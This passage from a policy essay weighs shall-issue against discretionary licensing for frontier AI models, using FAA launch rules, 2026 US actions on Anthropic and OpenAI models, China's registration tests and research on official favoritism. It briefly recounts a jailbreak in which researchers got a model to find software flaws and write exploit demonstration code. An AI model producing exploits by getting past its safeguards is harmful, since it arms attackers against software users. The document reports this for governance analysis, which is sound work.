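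The choice of tasks can weaken the result without changing the reported number. Suppose the 60 trials are really six tasks repeated ten times each, and the model either always or never succeeds at a given task. The test then has only six independent results. If the model fails all six tasks, that supports only the claim that it would succeed at fewer than about 39% of the wider set of tasks they represent. Testers must also decide which tools the model gets and whether its safeguards stay on. A model that refuses every request with its safeguards on might complete many of the tasks for someone who has removed them.

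If a statute requires only that applicants "pass the tests," the agency makes all these decisions and has much of the power that a shall-issue license is meant to remove. The agency should make these decisions in public, before anyone applies, and apply the same ones to every applicant in the same period.

### Deciding by the deadline

A deadline stops officials from refusing an application by waiting, but its effect depends on what happens when they miss it. Under the launch statute, officials who have not decided by day 120 must tell the applicant about unresolved issues. If they miss the 180-day deadline, they must notify two congressional committees within another 30 days, but the missed deadline doesn't give the applicant a license. Article 13 of the EU Services Directive goes further and treats a missed deadline as approval, unless a member state has an overriding public interest reason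 for a different arrangement.

Automatic approval after a missed deadline would be dangerous for frontier models, because an understaffed regulator could end up licensing a model that nobody had tested. A court order to decide within two weeks would still push officials to act, without that risk. The law could also require the regulator to refund the application fee.

At the end of a launch review, the FAA must either issue the license or refuse in writing with reasons. It can refuse on policy grounds as well as for casualty risk. After consulting the Defense and State Departments, it must issue a policy approval unless it finds that the launch would jeopardize national security, foreign policy interests or international obligations. It reviews the cargo on some of the same grounds. The "unless" wording slightly favors the applicant, but an applicant can't calculate in advance whether the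 State Department will object to its satellite. An AI license with both safety tests and a similar policy review would be shall-issue on the tests and close to discretionary on anything officials could call national security.

The launch statute also lets officials waive a requirement for one applicant, or even the need for a license, if they find that the waiver serves the public interest and doesn't jeopardize safety, national security or foreign policy. But a launch with people on board always needs a license or permit. A similar power in an AI law could benefit Tern's rival, so the law would need to require officials to publish each waiver and offer it to every applicant in the same position.

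### Appealing a refusal

An appeal means the official's decision isn't final. If the FAA refuses a launch license, the applicant can correct the problem and ask the agency to reconsider. The FAA then has at least 60 days to decide. The applicant can also ask for a hearing "on the record", which is guaranteed by the statute quoted in Counsel Stack's *Administrative hearings and judicial review*.

How much an appeal helps depends on the ground for refusal. If an AI regulator reported that a model had completed two of 60 tasks, a judge could check the count against the logs, but would need experts to decide whether a task was fair. If the ground was foreign policy, the judge would have little to check the decision against. An appeal also doesn't help a company whose application is still pending more data.

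### Renewing and revoking the license

Officials review an approved company again when it seeks to renew its license. A launch company applies for renewal at least 90 days before its license expires and can reuse its earlier material. The FAA may add or change conditions to protect safety, national security or foreign policy, so a company can't be certain of keeping its original terms.

An AI law would have to specify whether renewal uses the old tests or the latest ones. The old tests would give established companies an easier standard than newcomers. The change to Part 450 had a similar effect, because holders of existing launch licenses could stay under the older rules until March 2026, five years after the new ones took effect, and the industry complained that the new process was slower. The latest tests would treat everyone alike, but a company could lose permission for a product its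 customers already depend on. Smith recommended testing models continuously after deployment, which would make renewal less abrupt.

The power to revoke licenses gives a regulator back much of the judgment it loses when it has a duty to issue them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FAA may suspend or revoke a license if the company has not "complied substantially" with the rules, or if doing so is necessary to protect safety, national security or foreign policy. It can also suspend a license after a serious injury if more are likely, though the suspension must be as brief as possible. For smaller violations, it can impose fines of up to $100,000 a day. In 2024, it proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX for allegedly breaking license requirements on two launches.

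Revoking a rocket license works because it prevents future launches. Revocation would also work for an AI model that runs only on its developer's computers. It would do little about a model that the public can download, since nobody can recall the copies. The tests for downloadable models should probably be stricter, because the licensing decision before release is the only one that can be fully effective.

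### Delays and reforms

The launch system has been safe so far, but many applicants think it is slow. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Industry Critical of the FAA for Space Launch Licensing Delays* quotes Kelvin Coleman, then the FAA's head of commercial space, saying that the agency had made 49 license determinations in 11 years and took an average of 151 days to issue a new license. If the FAA counts days as the statute does, that average leaves out the talks before it accepts an application and any time the clock was stopped.

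In September 2024 SpaceX blamed "superfluous environmental analysis" for the delay of its fifth Starship flight. The FAA replied that the company had changed its launch plan and submitted the new environmental information late, according to AVweb's *FAA Under Fire For Space Launch Licensing Delays*. The dispute was about environmental review, not the casualty limits. Under the launch statute, most other federal requirements that apply to a launch are also requirements for the license, so the full list of criteria is much longer than the table of numerical limits.

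An FAA official told reporters that SpaceX also received most of his office's resources because it conducted most of the operations, according to SpaceNews. The company accounted for 80% of the hundreds of overtime hours his staff worked each month. That may be a fair way to divide the work, but a duty to grant licenses doesn't prevent a small applicant from waiting behind a large one.

Complaints continued under the new rules. In February 2025 the House Science Committee (2025) asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the FAA accepts and approves applications. In a letter quoted by The Journal of Space Commerce, the committee wrote that Part 450 had often delayed licenses instead of speeding them up. President Trump ordered a review of the rules in August 2025.

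The changes came in 2026, and in March all launch licensing moved to Part 450. By then, the FAA had issued 14 licenses under it in five years (FAA, 2026), but the number of flights was much higher because one license can cover many launches. In July the agency proposed a power to waive environmental and other requirements from 13 federal laws, according to Reuters' *US FAA proposes streamlining of commercial space licensing rules* (2026). In October it proposed more flexible ways to show equal safety and a single submission for three of the required analyses. The three November proposals, which include the clearer casualty calculation, are open for comment until December 9. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* also announced a hiring drive and a major overhaul of the rules for 2027.

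None of these proposals had shortened a review by early December, so it is too soon to judge them. But the FAA is planning to overhaul its main rulebook about six years after issuing it, even though the physics of falling debris hasn't changed. An AI regulator should expect to rewrite its tests much more often, and it will need the staff to do so while handling applications.

### Why a government might still choose it

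The best argument for a shall-issue license is that Tern and its rival face the same test and the same pass mark. An official who wants to help the rival has to falsify a result, depart from a published procedure or grant a waiver, all of which leave evidence. Tern can test its own model before spending money on an application, and investors can estimate its chances. If Tern's application is refused, a judge can check the refusal against the criteria without deciding whether the model is good for the country. These advantages are greatest for companies without friends in government.

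Shall-issue licenses are worth having only if their tests measure the danger. For a rocket, engineers can calculate where debris would fall and how many people live there. FAA rules require their methods to give results at least as cautious as evidence from earlier accidents and tests. The FAA needs these calculations because its clean record is weak evidence that launches stay within the risk limits. By 2023 it had licensed about 676 launches and reentries, and no member of the public had been hurt. Even if every one had carried ten times the permitted risk, the chance of no casualties would still have been about 50%.

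AI test scores don't reliably predict how many people a model would harm. Guha and colleagues cite a 2023 class exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training tested whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Today's models can do far more, but the measurement problem remains. A regulator that counts dangerous answers can refuse a model that is no more helpful than a search engine, or approve one that gives real help in a form the testers didn't count. A better test would compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet, on work that resembles the real task. Such a trial needs volunteers, laboratories and time, and the regulator would have to fit it within its own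 deadline.

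## How do the United States and China approve AI models now?

Officials in both the United States and China have kept AI models off the market or decided who could use them, though neither country has a shall-issue license for models and neither government calls its present system a license. The American practice grew out of separate decisions in 2026, most of them about cybersecurity. China's system is older and more orderly, and since 2024 it has included published numerical tests.

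### Mythos and the canceled order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

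At first Anthropic chose the users. On April 30 the Trump administration told the company that it opposed giving access to about 70 more organizations, according to Bloomberg and Wall Street Journal reports that AI Law Wiki summarizes.

The government could already test such models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes CAISI's public agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. A poor result didn't stop a company from releasing a model, so these assessments were not approvals.

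The White House then drafted an executive order to make early government access more formal. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, but the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

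The leaked draft would have let developers give the government access up to 90 days before release. That is a long time in this industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised version on June 2 with the 90 days cut to 30. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the government's own defenses against hackers. Section 3 deals with new models and sets out this process:

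- Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold on it.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
- Developers may ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
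- Developers and officials work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it before the public does. The order also gives officials no power to refuse a release if their tests go badly, and Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

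Formally, the process has a fairly precise criterion, which is whether a model's benchmark result crosses the threshold. But the criterion is secret, so it gives developers little of the protection that a published one would. Tillipman notes that the NSA director can designate a model without a request from its developer, that officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and that the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. She accepts that the test questions should stay secret but objects to keeping the standard secret.

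American export rules are a precedent for separating public thresholds from classified assessment methods. As De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the rules have for decades published thresholds such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, so companies could work out whether the rules covered them without knowing the government's methods.

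Even a developer that disliked the process had reasons to take part. The large developers all sell to the government or want to, and Tillipman expects agencies to favor suppliers whose models have gone through the evaluation. The companies had also watched Anthropic's dispute with the government. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. In March, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but the other developers had seen how the government might respond to a dispute.

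### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense.

Three days later, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive under export control laws. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

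Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter ordering the suspension cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Officials told the company only verbally about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Hellard, in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, adds that Amazon's chief executive had reportedly discussed the issue with US officials, though as a concern about frontier models in general.

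Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what the jailbroken model had done. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, a rule banning models for this behavior would have covered much of the industry, yet the government restricted only Anthropic's models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Because officials stated no criterion to compare it with, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a false refusal or a justified one.

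The company restored access to its models through talks with the government. It trained a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

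Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that day that a license was "no longer required" to export the models, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). For 18 days, sharing these models with foreigners had required an export license, which the government grants at its discretion. The disclaimer in the June 2 order didn't prevent this because it covers only powers that Section 3 might seem to create, not the government's powers under the export laws.

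The letter also linked the decision to promises from Anthropic. According to DW, citing a copy seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other things. Anthropic's own list of commitments included earlier government access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a large amount of computing power for government testing and research. A formal license might well have included similar conditions, but every applicant could have read them in advance.

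### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The government imposed controls on Anthropic after a model launch. Less than two weeks later, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a model's release.

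OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report a milder description from the company, which said that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

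The model hadn't failed any published test. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the strongest version, Sol, stayed below the "Cyber Critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It also wrote that government control over access should not become the long-term default, because such control kept the best tools from people defending computer systems, among others.

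CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told reporters that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official disputed the source's description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

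OpenAI could in principle have refused the request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that refusal was unrealistic because the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat. The timing supports this, but OpenAI said it agreed because cooperation was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

### Who gets a model early

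Choosing a model's first users soon became a separate kind of approval. In July, CNBC reported that the government was now deciding who could use the most powerful models, including through Anthropic's Glasswing program and OpenAI's similar Daybreak program. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that the report relied on two anonymous sources and that the White House described participation as voluntary. A new federal program, Gold Eagle, would authorize a central body to choose the partners.

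These choices matter because a company with early access can repair its systems before attackers get similar tools, while a competitor without it has to wait. By De Mooy's count, about 100 organizations had access in early August, but the government had published no criteria for joining them. Frazier and Rozenshtein had already warned in May that a role in choosing trusted partners would let officials favor some companies over others, although they still thought the draft order was worth having.

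### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it at the start of August. The White House then decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official replied that the government had no duty to broadcast all unclassified information.

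Some details of the framework leaked from a meeting with companies on August 4. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models, which the public can't download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", so the part that companies have seen is a standard rather than a rule. The threshold that might make it precise is classified.

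The framework leaves out open models, which is strange for a safety review because nobody can recall these models after their release.

The secrecy is hardest on companies that weren't briefed. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that these companies would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework included or who the trusted partners were. Tern, the small company in the earlier example, could not tell from any public document whether its model was covered, while its well-connected rival might have heard the answer at the White House.

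De Mooy observed that the GPT-5.6 episode also left it unclear when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension and what happens when time runs out. She proposed that developers be free to release a model when a fixed period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why.

### Auditors by December 31

In the fall, the administration turned from individual models to the companies' internal controls. On September 29, Trump signed an AI safety accord with six companies, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), oversees the accord under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

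On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, set up an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

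None of this is a license, because the accord is nonbinding and sets no penalty for missing a date. The companies also have not agreed when the auditors must finish their work. An unfavorable audit report could still influence officials who are considering whether to ask for a release to be delayed.

The government's testing center, CAISI, has become less independent and less open. About a week after the June order, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. White House officials had also recently asked its staff to report to them informally, according to the same Associated Press story on PBS News.

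### Is the American practice a license?

The table compares the main American decisions of 2026 by what a company could know about them and what it could do in response.

| Decision | Published criterion | Who decided | Reasons given | Way to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | None; the threshold is classified | Director of the NSA | Shared with developers "as appropriate" | The order creates none |
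| June 12 controls on Fable and Mythos | None beyond national security | Commerce Department | Letter without details, verbal account of a jailbreak | Anthropic used private talks |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None | Two White House offices made the request; CAISI tested the model | General security concerns | None, as officially there was no decision |
| Early access for partners | None | The government, according to CNBC | None published | None known |

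Critics with very different politics have concluded that this is licensing. In the June piece for the Foundation for American Innovation quoted earlier, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that the administration didn't seem to know what standards a developer would have to meet. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did.

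The libertarian Cato Institute went further and called the arrangement worse in some ways than a formal license. It dislikes how the Food and Drug Administration approves new drugs, but the agency must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a law that Congress wrote and oversees. When the White House restricted Fable, nobody outside the talks knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

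The White House denies that it approves model releases. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it wrote on social media after the June order that it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Read literally, the denial has some merit, since no company has to apply before it releases a model, and Anthropic released Fable without asking for permission.

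Another, more practical defense is that Congress had passed no law for a case like Mythos, which showed in April that a model could find thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. According to DW, the administration worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse these systems. Some critics accept part of this defense. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate", and De Mooy called security review before release reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses.

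Others thought Anthropic had invited the controls. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it. Anthropic supports a power to block models, as Amodei's proposal shows, but wants the process to be transparent and set by statute.

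Both sides are partly right. The United States has no general license that every frontier developer must get, but officials can demand one at short notice, as they did on June 12, so their requests are hard to refuse. This arrangement has the main drawback of a discretionary license, because a developer can meet every known requirement and still be unable to release its model. It lacks even the usual application, deadline and written decision. Its advantage is speed. Officials acted within days of a new model's launch, without waiting for someone to write a test, though it is much less clear whether they acted on a real danger. Several bills in Congress would replace this practice with a statute, and the legal basis for the practice is open to dispute.

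### China's registration system

China has written down many more of its tests. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Measures took effect that August and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a company that develops a model for research or internal use without offering it to the public there.

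Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". Regulators read this phrase broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The filing is called *bei'an* in Chinese, which means putting something on record, and English writers usually call it registration.

The Measures state duties in general words. Services must uphold "core socialist values", for example, and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. The numbers came in February 2024 in a technical document called TC260-003, from the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and kept the main thresholds:

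| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
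| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The main question bank must cover 31 risks in five groups, ranging from subversion and ethnic discrimination to theft of trade secrets and unreliable answers in specialized fields such as medicine. A model that refused every sensitive question would pass the refusal test, so the company must also show that the model answers ordinary questions about subjects such as Chinese history, culture and geography (last row of the table).

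The Chinese tests mostly measure what a model says, while the American benchmark measures what a model can do to computer systems. A model with the skills of Mythos could pass the Chinese tests if it gave acceptable answers, and a harmless model could fail them because of its answers about politics.

A company does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them before the national office does. Companies that build an application on someone else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure. The CAC counted 302 registered generative AI services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and the total had passed 600 by the end of 2025. Registration is therefore routine for a large industry, whereas the American decisions concerned a handful of models.

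### Why passing the Chinese tests is not enough

No provision obliges the CAC to register a service that reaches the pass marks, so the Chinese system is not a shall-issue license, even though it uses many exact numbers.

The thresholds do not create such a duty because the documents that contain them are not binding. The "T" in "GB/T" marks a national standard as recommended rather than mandatory, and TC260-003 stated that authorities could use it as a reference when judging a service. The Measures require an assessment, but they do not include the thresholds or guarantee any outcome for a good result.

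The Measures refer to an older procedure that does bind regulators. Under rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms, regulators must register a complete filing within 30 working days and give reasons if they reject an incomplete one. But in practice the CAC also runs a second, more demanding registration for generative AI, and the older rules have not made approval there automatic.

The tests also depend on judgment. A company writes its own question bank and decides which of its model's answers are acceptable. If it accepts 930 of 1,000 answers, the model passes, but an official who rejects 40 of those 930 would lower the score to 89%, which is too low to pass. The two could easily disagree by that much about a category as broad as "core socialist values".

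Officials also test the models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were giving models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked others in the industry what to change, guessed, and passed on its second attempt. The process took months. This is one company's account, but it fits a system in which the published tests are a minimum and officials have the final say.

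Under Article 38 of China's Administrative Licensing Law, officials must approve an applicant who meets the legal conditions, and if they refuse they must give reasons and explain how to appeal. The same law doesn't let ministries create new licenses through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are rules of that kind. By treating approval as a filing, or "registration", the CAC avoids that limit and leaves companies without a clear claim to the protections of Article 38. American companies are in a similar position when the White House insists that it grants no permission, because it then has no refusal to explain.

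## Does discretion lead to favoritism?

An official who can refuse a qualified applicant controls something that applicants will pay for. A bribe is the crudest form of payment, and most others are legal. A company can give money to the campaigns of politicians who oversee the official. It can hire her former colleagues as lobbyists, or let her know that a well-paid job is waiting when she leaves government. Politicians can also use the power as a threat, by refusing licenses to companies that supported the other party. An official can also favor a company without getting anything in return. If she has worked with the engineers at Tern's rival for years, she may accept the rival's test results but ask Tern, which she doesn't know, to repeat its tests.

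Familiarity helps incumbents because officials know them best. Campaign money and retaliation help political allies, and can hurt an incumbent that has supported the other side. Anthropic was already one of the largest AI developers when the government restricted Fable and Mythos, a few months after the company and the government had fallen out over military contracts. Subsidies for small applicants might offset the advantages of incumbents, but they would not help a large company in a dispute with the government.

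### Bribery over gun permits

Discretionary gun permits have led to some well-documented corruption cases. In 2016 federal prosecutors charged a member of a Brooklyn neighborhood patrol with bribing officers in the License Division of the New York City police. He had boasted of getting about 150 permits for clients and had offered an officer $6,000 for each new one. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 32 months in prison, and several officers later pleaded guilty too. Prosecutors said two of them had retired to start a business helping permit applicants and planned to bribe their former colleagues.

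Laurie Smith, the sheriff of Santa Clara County, California, rarely gave carry permits to ordinary residents. In 2022, days after she resigned, a civil jury found her guilty of corruption, largely for favoring campaign donors and other influential people when issuing permits. Prosecutors separately alleged that two of her aides had held back permits for Apple's security staff until the company promised the sheriff's office about $70,000 worth of iPads. They also charged Apple's head of security, who denied wrongdoing.

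Two scandals aren't enough to estimate how often officials sell permits. They also don't show that a shall-issue law would have ended the bribery. Some of the New York bribes were for faster processing or a lighter background check, and an applicant who fails a published condition still has a reason to pay for a lighter check.

### Party donations and tariff exemptions

There is much better data on tariff exemptions, which resemble discretionary licenses because a company applies, officials compare the application with published criteria, and they may still refuse it. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies exemptions from the tariffs that the first Trump administration imposed on Chinese goods from 2018. The Office of the US Trade Representative alone decided each application. It was supposed to consider whether the tariff would seriously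 harm American interests, whether substitutes were available outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China.

Officials approved 1,022 (14.6%) of the 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies in the study. Fotak and colleagues compared the outcomes with each company's political spending in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ) in donations to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. For lobbying, the increase was 2.15 points. Companies also did better if their lobbyists had worked for the Trump administration or later joined it, but companies that donated to the president's inauguration did not do better.

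Applications that met the official criteria were more likely to succeed, so politics wasn't the only factor. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending, officials would have approved about 928 applications instead of 1,022. The net difference of about 94 understates the distortion, because it subtracts the approvals that companies lost by giving to Democrats from those that other companies gained.

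Lobbying might help for the innocent reason that lobbyists can give officials useful information. But donating to Democrats doesn't leave a company with less to tell the government, so the penalty for those donations looks like retaliation. The pattern held when the researchers left out strongly Republican states and the industries that give most to Republicans, though the lobbying result was weaker and lost statistical significance in several of these checks. Companies choose whether to donate, so some unmeasured difference between donors could still explain part of the pattern. The researchers also acknowledge, in a brief for the Cato Institute, that their findings cover a single administration.

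Fotak and colleagues found no link between political spending and approval in 14,671 requests under the same government's second exemption process, which covered steel and aluminum tariffs. The Commerce Department posted those requests for public comment, and an inspector general oversaw the process. But the department approved almost 89% of the requests. A favor is worth less when approval is that common, so we can't conclude from the comparison that oversight alone prevented political favoritism.

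### Suppliers in Hungary and Italy

Officials also use discretion when they choose suppliers. Reforms in Hungary and Italy gave them more of it, which let economists compare their choices before and after. From 2011, Hungarian public bodies could invite at least three companies of their choice instead of holding an open auction when they expected goods or services to cost less than 25 million forint (about $90,000). In *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2017) examined about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014. The share awarded by invitation rose from about 3.5% to more than half.

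Many officials set the expected value of a contract just under the limit to avoid an auction. Szucs estimated that they would sacrifice 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to do this when a politically connected company took part.

This maneuvering makes the effect of discretion harder to measure, because the officials who avoid auctions may already have been the worst buyers. Contracts just below the limit went to companies about 32% less productive than the winners just above it. After correcting for the maneuvering, Szucs estimated that discretion itself lowered winners' productivity by 10–12% and raised prices by 6–8%. The published version of the study, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), also found that discretion benefited companies with ties to the party in central government.

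Italy's reform, also in 2011, made it easier for officials to negotiate contracts for public works worth between €500,000 and €1 million. They had to consult at least ten companies but no longer had to accept bids from everyone. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2018) compared 9,079 municipal tenders worth €200,000 to €800,000. The contracts below €500,000 served as a control group because officials could already negotiate them.

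Relative to that group, negotiated contracts above €500,000 became 16 percentage points more common. The share of winners with a current or former local politician among their managers or owners rose by 3.6 points, or roughly 45%, since about 8% of all winners had such a tie. Winners' labor productivity fell by about 9%.

Baltrunaite and colleagues also had data on the losing bidders in 3,750 tenders. The reform reduced the number of bidders by 13, compared with an average of 42, but connected companies became no more common among the losers. Officials therefore seem to have favored connected companies more when picking a winner than when deciding whom to invite. Most of the effect came from municipalities with a higher risk of corruption, less educated officials and politicians, or poor records of how earlier projects had turned out.

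### Where discretion did little harm or helped

Another study of Italian public works, *The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2016), reached a more favorable conclusion about discretion. It compared projects just below the value at which an open auction became compulsory with projects just above it. Below that value, officials could choose whom to invite, and the same company was more likely to win repeated contracts from the same public body. But these projects did not turn out worse on the available measures.

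In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers say that discretion had no effect on the discount that winners offered or on cost overruns. Works very close to the limit even finished sooner. Companies that had won before also completed later works faster, and those with better records were more likely to win again. This suggests that officials were using what they had learned about their contractors. That is less reassuring for Tern, because an honest official who rewards good records puts a newcomer without one at a disadvantage, even when its work is just as good.

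*Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) tested directly for corruption and found little overall harm from discretion. It matched a confidential list of people whom Italian authorities suspected of corruption to more than 200,000 public works auctions from 2000 to 2016. Negotiated contracts went to companies under investigation no more often than openly auctioned ones did, unless officials had invited fewer bidders than the law required. In those cases, an investigated company was 1.9 percentage points, or 11%, more likely to win.

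Negotiated contracts grew from 10% of the total in 2006 to 60% in 2012. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that this increased the number of investigated winners by only 0.05%, and they find that the extra discretion was associated with 14% shorter delays. Their data can't show corruption that the authorities never suspected. The result is also compatible with the rise in politically connected winners, because officials can choose a politician's company over a better one without committing a crime.

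In India, discretion helped officials find the worst polluters. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at some factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials used their own judgment, they inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times.

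Duflo and colleagues then used a model based on the experiment to estimate that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the officials had poor information about pollution. This is a good argument for letting an AI regulator decide which models to examine most closely. It is a weaker argument for letting the regulator refuse a license at will, because the Indian officials were enforcing existing emission limits.

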